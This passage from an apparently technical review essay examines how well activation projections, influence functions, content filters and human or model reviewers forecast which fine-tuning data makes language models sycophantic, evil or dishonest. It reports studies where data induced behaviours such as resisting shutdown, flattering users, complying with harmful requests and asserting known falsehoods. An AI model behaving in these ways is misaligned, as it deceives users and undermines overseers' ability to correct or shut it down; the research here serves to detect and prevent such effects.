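The projection scores rank Tülu 3's stages correctly on two of the three benchmarks. On the same two, they rank OLMo 3's two stages in the wrong order, because the preference data has the higher projection but the smaller effect. On the third benchmark, pushback, the scores rank OLMo 3's stages correctly and Tülu 3's incorrectly.

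The mismatch is even clearer in SmolLM3. Its mid-training and SFT data have nearly equal projections, 0.020 and 0.025, but sycophancy on the pushback benchmark fell from 65.9% to 24.5% over mid-training and then rose to 53.4% over SFT. The 65.9% is less reliable than the other two figures because base models often produce malformed answers, but the rise during SFT doesn't depend on it.

Yang and colleagues attribute the larger role of SFT partly to the volume of data. SFT used about 43 times as many examples as preference training for SmolLM3, 17 times as many for OLMo 3 and 7 times as many for Tülu 3. Volume surely matters, but it can't be soundly combined with a centred projection, because the projection's zero point is arbitrary. Multiplying OLMo 3's scores by the number of examples gives SFT about 13 times the exposure of preference training, but if the zero point were 0.05 higher, the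 ratio would be about 2.

The average projection also suits preference training poorly, because that training learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected responses. Yang and colleagues computed that difference and found that the chosen responses projected higher on the sycophancy direction in all three model families. So the preference data pushes towards that direction, but only OLMo 3 became more sycophantic on all three benchmarks.

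Results for individual datasets were more consistent, as the four highest-scoring datasets were SFT datasets for every model. But the direction may partly measure warmth of tone, because high-scoring examples tended to contain words such as "glad" and "fun" and to describe named people, while low-scoring ones were drier and more factual. The OLMo 3 results are particularly doubtful because adding the direction at the layer used for scoring raised judged sycophancy by only 0.8 points (standard error 3.4), compared with 26.5 points for SmolLM3 and 20.2 for Tülu 3.

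None of these results is a controlled forecast, and Yang and colleagues say the scores can't establish causes. They scored the data using the finished models, which had already been trained on it, although directions from the base models led to the same conclusions. Each training stage also starts from the model the previous stage produced, and the training method changes along with the data. OLMo 3's largest jump on opinions (11.7 points) came from a final stage of reinforcement learning. That stage's published data contains prompts and rewards but no responses, so it couldn't be scored.

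In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) changed part of Dolci, the open data behind OLMo 3's later stages, and kept the rest of the pipeline fixed. They rewrote the responses to 5% of the SFT prompts to show a trait such as overconfidence or formality, and replaced 5% of the preference pairs with ones that favoured it. These changes induced each of the five traits they tried in Llama-3.1-8B. They were testing ways to suppress the traits, not the accuracy of a forecast, but the result suggests that a dataset's average score could barely change even when the new data induces a trait. If the rewritten responses project 2 units higher than the originals, the average for the whole dataset rises by only 0.1.

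Bhalla and colleagues also list sycophantic responses among the behaviours that appear after training on Dolci preference data. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' findings, because OLMo 3 is the only model in their study whose sycophancy rose on all three benchmarks during preference training.

### What a correlation across datasets can show

The usual summary of a forecast's accuracy is the Pearson correlation $r$ between dataset scores and trait shifts. It is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Each dataset costs a training run, so the number of points is generally small and the uncertainty large. The standard way to estimate that uncertainty transforms $r$ so that its error is roughly normal:

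$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

With $r = 0.9$ and $n = 12$ independent datasets, $z$ is 1.47 with a standard error of 0.33. The 95% interval for $z$ is 0.82 to 2.13, which converts to 0.67 to 0.97 for $r$. Squaring $r$ gives the share of the variation in trait shifts that the score accounts for, which could be anywhere from 45% to 94%. With five datasets and $r = 0.8$, the 95% interval for $r$ is −0.28 to 0.99.

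The formula assumes independent datasets, which is rarely true in practice. Twelve datasets might consist of four subjects with three grades of error each, all from the same prompts and the same generating model. In the extreme case where the grades of a subject add no independent information, $n$ is 4 and the interval for $r = 0.9$ runs from −0.45 to almost 1. The right value of $n$ will usually be between 4 and 12. For the twenty wrong-answer datasets, the correlation of 0.78 for machiavellianism has an interval of about 0.52 to 0.91 if all twenty are independent, and a wider one if the effective number is closer to four.

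Nghiem and colleagues tested their monitor on 468 saved checkpoints, and it missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. But the checkpoints come from 36 training runs on only three datasets, so the results are good evidence of how the monitor performs during those runs and much weaker evidence of how it would perform on a new dataset.

A mix of blatant and clean datasets can also produce a high correlation by itself. Suppose half the datasets are clean, half are full of villainous answers, and the score is useless for ranking datasets within either half. If the averages of the two halves differ by six within-half standard deviations on both the score and the trait shift, the overall correlation is 0.9. The score has only separated villainous answers from clean ones, which any reader could do. An informative test needs many datasets between these extremes, or a separate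 correlation for each half.

Fitting a line to existing results is also easier than forecasting new ones. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject, then compared how often the trait appeared in that subject and in others. After they transformed the rates with the probit function, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, a single line for each of the 14 main pairs of subjects fitted all the models closely, with $R^2$ (the share of variation accounted for) of at least 0.9.

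When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the lines to four models and predicted the fifth, the median $R^2$ was still 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe answers. One cause is that the slope can depend on the model. The slope between unsafe sports advice and unsafe medical advice was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the others. Their task was also easier than predicting behaviour from a dataset score, because they predicted a fine-tuned model's behaviour from other behaviour of the same fine-tuned model.

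Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *Persona Vectors*, ran a stricter test in *Alignment Forecasting*. They withheld both datasets and models, including the five most capable models, so that every test case combined new data with a new model. They counted a behaviour as having emerged only if the increase was statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in that model. This happened in about 22% of the 426 test cases, so a forecaster that always answered "no" would be right about 78% of the time.

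They therefore also report how often a forecaster ranks a case in which the behaviour emerged above one in which it did not. Their best forecaster, which has a language model read the dataset, did this about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It uses no projections, but a projection score could be tested the same way. Until one is, a high correlation on a developer's own datasets mainly supports using the score to rank similar datasets.

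### Noise in the judge

The measured trait shifts also contain errors, because a language model usually assigns the ratings. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate how evil responses were from 0 to 100, and rated 200 of the responses by hand. The two sets of ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.60 and a Pearson correlation of 0.61. On 1,000 responses, GPT-5.4's ratings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.60 with those of two other language models.

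Li and colleagues take these figures as evidence that the judge is reliable, which seems generous for single responses. If the human ratings are correct, the judge's ratings share only about 37% of their variation, and a perfect forecast of how evil each response is would correlate with the judge's ratings at only 0.61. With 200 responses, the 95% interval for that correlation is about 0.51 to 0.69. Some of the disagreement must come from errors in the human ratings. Judging evil is also harder than judging wrong arithmetic, where the two OpenAI models agreed at 0.90, although models from the same company may share mistakes.

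A trait score is an average over many responses, so random errors largely cancel. How much the remaining noise matters depends on how different the fine-tuned models really are. If the noise is unrelated to the forecast, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{shift}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{shift}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}/k}}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{shift}}$ is the spread of the true trait shifts across datasets, $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ is the judge's error on a single response, and $k$ is the number of responses per model. Say the judge's error is 25 points, each model gives 200 responses, and the true correlation is 0.9. If the trait shifts have a spread of 10 points, the observed correlation is 0.89 and the noise hardly matters. If they have a spread of only 2 points, it drops to 0.67. Noise therefore does most damage among nearly clean datasets, where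 a developer most needs a forecast because reading the text doesn't settle the matter.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that all go the same way. A judge may rate blunt answers as more evil than polite ones with the same content. If the trait direction also captures bluntness, blunt training data will raise both the projection and the judge's ratings, for a reason that has little to do with evil. The standard recipe makes this more likely when the same judge selects the responses used to compute the direction and rates the fine-tuned model. Using a different judge for the outcome would help if it doesn't share the bias. Human ratings of a sample from every fine-tuned model would be better, because they would show whether the judge's errors differ between datasets.

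## Whether removing high-scoring examples reduces the trait

A dataset's average score can be right even when the scores of its individual examples are mostly noise, because the noise cancels in the average. A developer who wants to clean a dataset instead of discarding it needs the individual scores to be right. The usual test goes like this:

1. Score every example and rank the examples by score.
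2. Make one copy of the dataset without the highest scorers, and another without the same number of lowest scorers.
3. Fine-tune the original model separately on each copy.
4. Measure the trait in both fine-tuned models.

If the ranking is good, removing the highest-scoring examples lowers the trait more than removing random examples does, and removing the lowest-scoring examples raises it. The comparison with random removal is necessary because removing any examples also shortens training.

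A test that takes less compute is to check the ranking against labels. Researchers often build these datasets by mixing good and bad examples, so they know which is which. They can calculate the AUC, the probability that a random bad example scores higher than a random good one. But labels don't show which bad examples change the model most.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method that better identified bad advice was slightly worse for choosing which examples to remove. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on a mixture of half good and half bad advice, and ranked the examples with influence functions and with WildGuard, a classifier for unsafe text. WildGuard separated good from bad advice almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 against 0.9171 for influence functions. About 4% of the examples at the top of the influence ranking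 were good advice. Even so, removing the top 20% of that ranking left the model slightly less misaligned than removing the top 20% of WildGuard's. The bad advice near the top of the influence ranking apparently had more effect per example than the bad advice near the top of WildGuard's.

Two training runs on the same data can give different results, so Paulo's group trained 12 models for each condition, using four random initialisations and three orderings of the data. They also repeated some of the remaining examples so that every run had the same number of updates. This barely changed the results, so shorter training doesn't explain them.

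### Projections against influence functions

Kowal and colleagues ran the most direct test of trait projections. They used four datasets: opinions full of conspiracy theories and invented statistics, bad medical advice, insecure code, and wrong answers to GSM8K problems. Half of each dataset was benign. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA for one pass through the data, and measured evil and sycophancy. They ranked the examples by raw projection, projection difference, ordinary influence functions, and Concept Influence, the variant of influence functions that targets a trait direction.

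They report that removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the trait score in every setting, but their own mathematics results include an exception. The methods compared as follows.

| Model and trait | How the rankings compared |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, evil | Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. The projections beat influence functions on opinions and medical advice, but were less reliable on mathematics. |
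| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | Projection difference and Concept Influence beat influence functions on all four datasets. Projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice. |
| Llama-3.1-8B, evil | Influence functions did worse than the methods that use a trait direction. |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy | Influence functions again did worse. Raw projection did particularly well on opinions and medical advice. |

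Kowal and colleagues suggest that the projection difference did well on sycophancy because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic before training, at about 5%. Only the projection difference accounts for this baseline.

The influence functions in this comparison may have been weaker than necessary. Kowal and colleagues calculated them by estimating each training example's influence on the fine-tuned model's five most evil answers to the test questions, but those answers also contained material unrelated to evil. One answer about revenge recommended buying a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech law. The kinds of training text with the most influence on it concerned legal terms, tax relief and food. For the same answer, Concept Influence picked out text about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

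Paulo and colleagues avoid much of this problem by using ten answers to each question and weighting each answer by how far its rating is from the question's average. Aligned and misaligned answers then get weights with opposite signs, so whatever they have in common cancels. Ordinary influence functions might have come closer to matching Concept Influence if they had used a contrast like this.

On the other hand, the gradient methods had an advantage because they used answers to the same questions later used to test the retrained models. This probably matters little, since the results were much the same when Paulo and colleagues calculated influence from half of their questions and tested on all of them.

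### Why mathematics mistakes are harder

Kowal and colleagues conclude that projections work when the training data and test questions cover similar subjects, and become unreliable when the subjects are very different. Their examples make this plausible for the evil trait. The bad medical advice in the training data includes a claim that skipping every third insulin dose can help a diabetic, and instructions for a child on hiding a crash diet from their parents. The harm is visible in the text, and it resembles the harm that the evil direction represents and that the judge later checks for.

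In one of the mathematics problems, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. The wrong solution doubles 48 instead of halving it, and gets a total of 144 clips instead of 72. This error isn't malicious, so right and wrong solutions probably project almost equally onto the evil direction. Differences between the problems can then affect the projection more than the error does.

Suppose wrong solutions project 0.1 higher than correct ones on average, while projections within each group have a standard deviation of 1 because the problems cover different topics. If the projections are normally distributed, a random wrong solution outranks a random correct one only 53% of the time. Subtracting the projection of the model's own answer to each problem removes much of that variation. If it cuts the standard deviation to 0.1, this rises to 76%. This would explain why, for evil in Qwen,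 the projection difference did well on mathematics in cases where raw projection failed entirely to find the harmful examples.

On mathematics, the projection difference was still less reliable than influence functions. One likely cause is that it assumes the shift an example causes in the activations carries over unchanged to any question. Gradient methods don't assume this. The projection difference also ignores curvature, but that is probably a smaller problem. Paulo and colleagues found that plain cosine similarity between gradients, which doesn't use the Hessian, filtered nearly as well as influence functions, though they tested this on bad advice, not mathematics.

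However, the distance between the data's subject and the trait can't be the whole explanation. Wrong mathematics answers seem about as far from sycophancy as from evil, yet for sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference outperformed influence functions on mathematics too. The evidence that gradients are more robust on distant subjects therefore comes mainly from one trait in one model. The choice of trait direction may matter just as much. The filtering experiment didn't use the dishonesty or overconfidence directions, which Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found to track wrongness.

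### The insecure-code subset

Qwen2.5-7B had an evil score of about 1 after training on the full insecure-code dataset, but about 10 when Kowal and colleagues trained it on just the highest-ranked 10–20% of the examples. Testing only the first model would have made the dataset seem almost harmless.

Part of the increase must come from removing secure code, which makes up half of the full dataset but very little of the top of a good ranking. Training on a random sample of the insecure examples, equal in size to the selected subset, would show how much of the rest comes from differences between those examples. Either way, a dataset that tests as safe can become unsafe when someone selects part of it, and a forecast from the full dataset's average score can miss this risk too.

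The result also depends on the model. Insecure code caused no misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B, so removing examples had nothing to reduce.

### Unequal influence among bad examples

To study differences between bad examples, Paulo and colleagues used datasets that contain only bad advice. They trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, then asked it 44 questions, most of them unrelated to careers. Another model rated the answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers counted those rated below 3 as misaligned.

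| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| 20% with the most influence | about 40% |
| 20% with the least influence | almost 55% |

All of these examples are bad, so labels can't predict these differences. WildGuard's harm ratings did only slightly better. Removing the 20% it rated most harmful made no significant difference, and removing the 20% it rated least harmful raised misalignment to about 47%.

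Paulo and colleagues also divided the data into ten equal groups by influence and trained on each separately. Training on the lowest-influence group gave a misalignment rate about 20 points below that from training on a random tenth of the data, and training on the highest-influence group gave a rate about 20 points above it. The rate rose across the groups in between, though not at every step.

What makes an example influential is less clear. In one of the most influential examples, the advice to a digital strategist is to avoid all courses and just post on social media at random. In one of the least influential, an engineer with 14 years of experience asks for advanced courses and gets a recommendation for a free beginners' course. Influence was moderately correlated with how wrong and how overconfident a language model rated the advice, but selecting examples by these ratings changed misalignment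 less than selecting them by influence. Training on the least influential fifth also lowered the rate of bad career advice itself, from about 95% to just under 80%, so some of these examples are less effective at training the model to give such advice.

These scores came from gradients computed on the fine-tuned model and worked best on that model. They are good evidence that bad examples differ in their effects, but they don't show whether a projection computed before training would identify the same examples.

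The effects of individual examples also did not add up in this experiment. Removing a random 20% of the bad advice hardly changed the misalignment rate, which would have fallen from 45% to 36% if every example contributed equally. Training on a random 5%, or 295 examples, even gave slightly more misalignment than training on all 5,900. A filter that caught 90% of the bad advice would leave 590 examples, twice as many as were enough to produce the trait by themselves. Good examples in the mixture might offset some of the effect, but a filter may have to catch nearly all the bad ones before the trait falls much. Summing example scores is also a poor way to forecast the size of the shift, because doubling the dataset would double the sum without doubling the trait.

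### A small effect in ordinary conversations

Real datasets rarely contain as much bad data as these. Kowal and colleagues also tested their rankings on OpenAssistant Conversations (OASST1), which has more than 10,000 conversation trees written and annotated by people, about 2–3% of it toxic. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Base, a model without instruction training, on the English part. They then repeated the training on only the examples each method ranked safest. MT-Bench measures how well the model follows instructions over several turns.

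| Training data | Evil score | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 38 |
| All | 2.3 | 67 |
| Safest 5% by raw projection | 0.8 | 67 |

Full training raised the evil score by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale, and selecting examples by raw projection avoided 1.5 of those points without lowering the MT-Bench score. If every answer were either completely evil or completely harmless, the fully trained model would give an evil answer about once in 43 questions and the filtered one about once in 125. Under the same assumption, a difference of this size would be statistically significant only with about 520 or more answers from each model.

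The 0.8 also comes from the best model across all combinations of method and dataset size, and the best of many noisy results tends to look better than it is. Some of the improvement may come from training on less data, since the evil score rose with the amount of data. The natural comparison would be a random 5%, but Kowal and colleagues don't describe one for this test.

Keeping only 5% of the data is also a drastic way to avoid the 2–3% that is toxic. This didn't hurt performance here because so little data was enough for MT-Bench, but a company that fine-tunes on its own support conversations may need the details in the other 95%. Removing only the highest-scoring 5% would be closer to what such a company wants.

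Raw projection did best, which is somewhat surprising because the projection difference also accounts for where the model starts. One possible reason is that a base model often answers instructions badly, so subtracting the projection of its own answers would add noise rather than provide a useful reference.

### Finding harmful preference pairs

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, applied a related score to the preference data of OLMo 2 7B, an open model. They had noticed that preference training unintentionally made the model comply with some harmful requests when the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". The model complied 7.63% of the time on their test prompts, whereas before preference training it almost always refused.

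For each pair of chosen and rejected responses, $y^+$ and $y^-$, to a prompt $x$, their score is

$$s(x,y^+,y^-) = \cos\left(v,\; a(x,y^+) - a(x,y^-)\right)$$

This resembles the projection difference, but uses the rejected response in place of the model's own. On 150 prompts, the model gave harmless responses before preference training and harmful ones after it. The vector $v$ is the average activation for the harmful responses minus the average for the harmless ones, both measured in the model before preference training. Because the method needs harmful responses from the trained model, it explains a behaviour that has already appeared and doesn't forecast a new one.

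The researchers ranked all 378,341 pairs, then either removed the highest-ranked pairs or swapped their chosen and rejected responses, and repeated the preference training. For comparison, they used LESS, a method that compares gradients. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses.

| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Switch 3,000 | Switch 12,000 | Switch 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
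| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| Gradients (LESS) | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Activations | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |

Removing the top 30,000 pairs by activation score, about 8% of the data, cut harmful responses by 63%. In most of the top-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused, so the labels were wrong. Ranking by activations took a tenth of the processor time that ranking by gradients did.

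Gradients did better than activations when only 3,000 pairs were removed, but worse when 30,000 were. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients measure local sensitivity, which becomes noisy for examples unlike the target behaviour, while similarity between activations remains meaningful further down the ranking. Chance in training may also contribute, since their confidence intervals of about half a point cover variation between test prompts but not between training runs, and removing pairs at random gave results from 6.67% to 8.18%. The gap of almost three points at 30,000 is probably too large to be chance, but the smaller gaps in the table could be.

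Switching the preferences in 30,000 high-scoring pairs gave the largest reduction, 78%. Switching 30,000 random pairs gave nearly half that reduction, lowering the rate to 4.96%, so reversing that many preferences seems to weaken preference training in general. It also lowered GSM8K scores from 72.5% to between 68% and 69.5%, whichever ranking was used to choose the pairs, whereas removing pairs left the scores about the same.

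### When no particular examples are responsible

In the successful cases, an identifiable group of examples pushes the model towards the behaviour. Filtering can fail when there is no such group. *Under the Influence* (2026) makes this a condition for testing influence functions. Filtering must be able to isolate the property, and the property must come from specific examples rather than from interactions between examples.

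Many behaviours may not meet that condition. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) cites an experiment on seven behaviours of OLMo 3, in which researchers removed the top 10% or 25% of SFT documents as ranked by several attribution methods. For six of the seven behaviours, this did no better than removing random documents. This would happen if thousands of ordinary answers each reinforced a behaviour slightly, because the remaining documents would still reinforce it after filtering.

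Bhalla and colleagues had a similar difficulty with the traits they had planted in Llama-3.1-8B, even though they knew which responses they had rewritten. They compared four ways of suppressing the traits: filtering tokens out of the data, adding a prompt during training that accounts for the trait, steering the activations during training, and adjusting the reward. Filtering was less reliable than the other three for broad, diffuse traits.

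Removing high-scoring examples may fail to reduce the trait even if the ranking is right, since changing those examples in another way may work better. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) distinguishes a wrong ranking from an ineffective intervention by using the same influence ranking to select examples, then either changing their weight in training or rewriting their responses. A developer could do the same with projection scores. In a set of wrong mathematics solutions, for instance, correcting the highest-scoring ones would keep the problems in the dataset and replace the errors with examples of the right behaviour.

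## Comparison with content filters, language-model judges and human review

Most developers who screen training data use a content filter, a language-model judge or human review of a sample, rather than the model's activations. Projecting the activations is worthwhile only if it adds something to these checks.

Judging whether a text is harmful often doesn't tell a reviewer whether training on it will change a particular model. Training on insecure code requested for teaching changed a model little, while training on wrong sums that looked harmless changed a model a lot. This mismatch also occurs outside experiments. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) mentions a business-skills dataset that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. The dataset made the model more dishonest, which emerged only after deployment.

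Most published baselines for trait projections measure only whether the text is harmful. WildGuard's harm ratings, for example, poorly predicted which bad advice would misalign a model most.

### Two ways of teaching the same falsehood

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues built pairs of datasets that look equally harmless but have different effects on the model. They started with 20 facts and kept the 12 that Qwen3.6-27B clearly believed, because a model that never held the true version has no belief to contradict. For each fact, they generated answers to the same questions under three different instructions. For Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, these were:

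- **True control.** The instruction describes what happened, and the answers treat Leave as the winner.
- **Instructed-false.** The instruction tells the model to answer questions about Britain and the EU incorrectly, on the basis of the false claim that Remain won, and never to admit that the claim is false.
- **Immersive-false.** The instruction describes a world in which Remain won, including what followed, and tells the model that it knows this to be true.

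The questions didn't presuppose either referendum result. Some were directly about the referendum, while others were only loosely related to it, such as a request from someone in London to plan a weekend in Paris and list what to arrange before travelling. The researchers removed the instructions before fine-tuning, so the training data contained only questions and answers. For the instructed version, they also removed any answer that contained a hint that its claim was wrong.

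Both false versions taught the model to state the falsehood, but the immersive version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. If the framing made no difference, the immersive version would cause less misalignment for at least 11 facts about once in 300 tries. The count depends on the test questions. The instructed version caused more misalignment for all 12 facts on questions from Betley and colleagues, and for 11 on a set from the UK's AI Security Institute, where the two versions tied on a fact about mitochondria.

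The gap was widest for facts about Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, and almost disappeared for three others, including one about Jon Fosse's Nobel Prize.

### What the filters and projections detected

For seven of the facts, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues ran two content screens on 400 answers from each false dataset. One was Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta that labels a text safe or unsafe. The other was a GPT-4o judge that rated harm from 0 to 100, where a score of 60 or more counted as a flag. They also ran both screens on good and bad advice.

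| Dataset | Flagged by Llama Guard 4 | Flagged by the GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|
| False facts, either framing | at most 2.25% | at most 1.25% |
| Bad medical advice | 75.8% | 95.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| Good medical advice | 18.3% | 0% |
| Prudent financial advice | 48.8% | 0% |

Both screens detect overt harm, but neither flags the false facts. Llama Guard's flags depend on the subject as well as the harm. If 5% of a medical dataset were bad advice and the rest good, fewer than one in five of Llama Guard's flags would be correct at these rates.

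The two framings differ enough in wording that a simple word-counting classifier told them apart 89% of the time. When the researchers trained it on six facts and tested it on the seventh, its accuracy fell to 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. So it had mostly learned wording specific to each fact, which doesn't help with a new dataset.

Both framings of the false facts had higher trait projections than their true controls on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, with the largest difference on hallucination. But the two framings scored about the same, so the projections distinguished false facts from true ones but didn't show which framing would do more damage.

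That is the paper's main conclusion, though its results for individual facts are more mixed. The instructed version projected significantly higher on sycophancy for all seven facts, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations. It was also significantly higher on dishonesty for four facts and on manipulativeness for three. The immersive version was higher on evil for three facts and on callousness for three.

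Seven significant differences out of seven on one trait are unlikely to be due to chance. However, the instructed version came from a prompt to assert a claim and never qualify it, which is already a compliant stance. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues therefore think the sycophancy direction may be picking up their prompt rather than the coming misalignment, and they wouldn't expect the same signal in data written another way. A developer would also have had little reason to choose sycophancy in advance as the trait that matters for false statements about Pluto. It would help to know whether the facts with the largest sycophancy gaps also had the largest misalignment gaps.

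The comparison is also slightly unfair, because the content screens checked for harm rather than falsehood. A language model asked whether Britain is still in the EU would surely flag both versions, without needing a matched control. On this evidence, the projections beat a harm filter but may be no better than an ordinary fact-check.

### Surviving belief as an explanation

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think that a model becomes misaligned when it learns to assert something it still represents as false. They measure this with a truthfulness probe, a linear classifier that scores from a model's activations how true it takes a statement to be. The surviving belief in the true fact is

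$$b = \frac{\bar p_{\text{true}} - \bar p_{\text{false}}}{\sigma_{\text{control}}}$$

where $\bar p_{\text{true}}$ and $\bar p_{\text{false}}$ are the fine-tuned model's average probe scores on statements of the true and false versions, and $\sigma_{\text{control}}$ is the spread of its scores on unrelated prompts. Suppose the spread is 1. If statements that Leave won average 2.0 and statements that Remain won average 0.5, the surviving belief is 1.5, and the model still represents the truth while saying the opposite. If the averages are 0.3 and 0.8, it is −0.5, and the false version has taken over.

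For the instructed datasets, surviving belief correlated with misalignment at 0.96 on the questions from Betley and colleagues and at 0.77 on those from the AI Security Institute. For the immersive datasets, the correlation on the Betley questions was 0.80. Immersive training pushed surviving belief below zero for most facts, which fits its milder effect.

The correlations of 0.96 and 0.80 leave out the Pluto fact, where the model was more misaligned than its surviving belief would predict. With the remaining 11 facts, the 95% intervals are about 0.85 to 0.99 and 0.39 to 0.95. These are too narrow, because dropping a point for not fitting makes any correlation look stronger. Surviving belief also can't be the only factor, because misalignment rose more slowly for the immersive datasets at the same level of belief.

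Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning teaches the model a role along with the fact. The instructed answers come from a model playing someone who knowingly gives wrong answers, and the new model may learn to play the same role even though the instruction is gone. This would fit the inference account, in which training data is evidence about its author. Surviving belief might then be a by-product, because a model can learn to play a liar without changing what it believes. A stronger test would change the belief and keep the data fixed. The researchers could first make a model believe that Remain won, then train it on the instructed answers. If surviving belief is the cause, this model should become less misaligned than one that starts with the true belief.

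Surviving belief can only be measured after fine-tuning, so it isn't a forecast. Belief *before* training did track misalignment across the five grades of wrong answers, but it can't distinguish the two framings, because both start with the same fact and the same model. Surviving belief is useful after a knowledge update, when a developer can test whether the model represents the new fact as true, as well as whether it states it.

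### Judges and probes at detecting sycophancy

Activations can recognise a trait in text much better than a language-model judge, at least in reported results. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) compared the two on responses from Llama 3.1 8B. They had the model answer questions neutrally, then rewrite each answer three times to be more sycophantic and, separately, three times to be less so. The task was to classify each response as sycophantic, neutral or rejecting (pushing back against the user).

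The method starts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. It keeps the features that grow steadily stronger from one rewrite to the next and trains a simple classifier on them. The classifier was right 98.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro used as a judge, or 63.9% when the judge's prompt included examples.

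Much of this gap may come from the labels. A response counted as neutral if the model was instructed to be neutral, whether or not it succeeded. Another judge rated these "neutral" responses at 6.0 on average, on a scale from −10 (extreme rejection) to +10 (extreme sycophancy), so many of them seem to flatter the user. A judge that classified every sycophantic and rejecting response correctly but called all the neutral ones sycophantic would score 67%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, even though it might describe the text better than the labels do.

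The classifier also learned from labelled examples what each instruction produced, while the judge had only a description of sycophancy. On a separate set of questions about culture, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 85–87%, so the judge's disadvantage depends a lot on the material. A classifier that used all the features instead of a selected subset also reached 98.3% on the main dataset, though it did worse on new subjects.

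Even a perfect detector of flattery in training data wouldn't predict how fine-tuning will change a model. Like a raw projection, it wouldn't account for whether the model already flattered users in the same way. It also wouldn't show whether a model trained on flattering business advice would flatter users who ask medical questions.

### Forecasts by researchers and language models

Work on trait directions mostly uses human review to check the language-model judge. Moskvoretskii and colleagues showed two people 30 pairs of responses, where the judge had rated one response in each pair below 20 for evil and the other above 70. One person agreed with the judge on 28 pairs and the other on 29. This supports the judge's ratings when responses differ clearly, but it doesn't show how reliable they are in the middle of the scale. The comparison also covered only what the responses express, not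 how training on them would change a model.

Ye and colleagues asked people to forecast the outcome of fine-tuning. They first used automated searches to find datasets that read like ordinary training data but produce an unexpected behaviour that language models find hard to predict. They measured the effects by fine-tuning a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, on each dataset, which had about 150 examples. One dataset consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

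The human study used 64 datasets, eight for each of eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, acting distressed and speaking as if from the nineteenth century. Twenty-one machine-learning researchers who passed an attention check each judged eight datasets, choosing the behaviour they expected training to produce. They spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset.

Many of the datasets later turned out to produce several of the eight behaviours, so Ye and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it named any behaviour the dataset produced. They also reported results for the target behaviour alone.

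| Forecaster | Named any behaviour the dataset produced | Named the target behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 50% | 12.5% |
| Machine-learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The researchers did only slightly better than chance. Because 67% of the datasets made the model resist shutdown more, always giving that answer would have scored about 67%, which is higher than the researchers' score. This base rate also explains part of GPT-5.6 Sol's lead. When Sol missed the target behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", and most of its other correct answers came from doing so. The target-only column is therefore a better measure of insight into individual datasets, and Sol was still far ahead on that measure.

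The language-model reviewers probably had an advantage because they read each dataset in full, while the researchers saw ten examples by default and asked for more in only 35% of cases. A careful human reviewer who spent an afternoon reading might do better than 21%. However, the researchers knew that each dataset had some effect and had a list of eight to choose from, and a reviewer at a company would have neither advantage.

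The datasets are also deliberately harder than average. The researchers scored 24 points above chance on the datasets that language models found easiest and 5 points above chance on the hardest. The results therefore mostly apply to data whose effects are hard to predict from the text, rather than to more obvious cases such as villainous dialogue or dangerous medical advice.

*Alignment Forecasting* examines a question closer to the one a developer would ask. Chen and colleagues gave a forecaster a dataset, a model and a behaviour such as deception, and asked for the probability that training the model on the dataset would increase the behaviour. They measured the outcome with 200 multiple-choice questions per behaviour, each with one misaligned option. Some datasets were harmless, so "no change" was often the correct answer.

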